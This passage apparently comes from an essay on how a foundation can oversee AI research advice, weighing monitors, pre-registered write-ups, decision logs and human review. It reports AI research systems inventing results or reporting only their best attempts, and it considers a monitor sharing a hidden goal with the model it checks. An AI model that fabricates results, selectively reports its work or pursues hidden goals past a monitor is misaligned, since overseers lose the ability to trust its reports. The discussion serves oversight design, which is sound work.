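Chen and colleagues had agents propose methods, a monitor check their code, and a separate evaluator score the trained models. This separation makes ordinary cheating harder, but the agents and the monitor were all built on Claude Opus 4.8. If that model had a hidden goal, the monitor might share it. A foundation would get more protection from a monitor built on another company's model, although models from different companies also share many errors. The foundation could also have people repeat a sample of the checks.

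#### Keeping a log

According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, a team led by the computer scientist Nihar Shah found that two AI research systems invented results or reported only the best of several attempts. The misconduct was hard to spot, and the team wants logs of what an AI tried, what failed and what it reported. Chen and colleagues had their agents write up each method before seeing its results. The agents couldn't change the document afterwards, so they couldn't invent a new rationale once they knew the outcome.

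A log of research advice could record the foundation's questions and the AI's options, ranking, reasons and forecasts. If a developer later found a hidden goal in the model, the foundation could look up every decision the model had influenced and reopen the important ones. Logging takes little effort and is probably worth doing even for a foundation that trusts its advisor.

Reading the logs takes a lot of time. Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs from their few experiments. Reviewers also can't tell from a log of advice which projects the AI thought of but didn't mention, unless the log includes the AI's full reasoning.

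*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) recommends that a named researcher be responsible for each question a team pursues, give reasons for choosing it, and have real authority to reject the AI's proposals. It points out that nobody can observe whether a person truly chose a question that an AI had ranked first. Having to defend a choice might lead researchers to form their own view, but a busy researcher could also repeat the AI's reasons.

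### The case against relying on people

People are easily influenced by human advisors too. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) uses data from an earlier experiment to compare how people changed their beliefs after advice labelled as coming from a human or an AI. Their beliefs changed in similar ways under both labels, so a foundation that replaced its AI with a human consultant might follow the consultant just as readily.

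Human advisors also have interests. Companies prefer research that helps their products, and academics have reason to prefer research they can publish. Researchers crowd into popular fields even without AI influence. The drug companies described earlier changed a field's conclusions by funding honest scientists.

Even careful human decisions depend partly on luck. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and a second round would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Random disagreement is less dangerous than a shared bias, but it still makes human judgment a poor standard for evaluating AI advice.

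People who set research agendas may also depend on AI more than they appear to. Scientific American warns that AI can produce research far faster than people can read it. The 936 agents wrote 936 papers in 12 weeks. A person reading 40 hours a week, at half an hour per paper, would need almost 12 weeks to read them all. Many people will ask an AI for a summary instead, and the AI's choice of what to include will influence the agendas they set.

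Summaries and reviews based on text alone can also miss serious errors. Báo Mới reports that in the same project, checks that reran code and compared data overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. A foundation might learn more by having people examine a few important results closely than by having them skim everything.

Finally, an AI that is not misaligned may give a lot of valuable advice. Forming an independent view would take little money. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, 400 hours of work would cost $60,000, or 0.6% of the foundation's ten million dollars. Delay could be a much bigger problem. If a dangerous model is two years away and the staff take three months to decide, they use up an eighth of the time available. They could lose less time by immediately funding the projects that both they and the AI support, and spending the three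 months on the rest.
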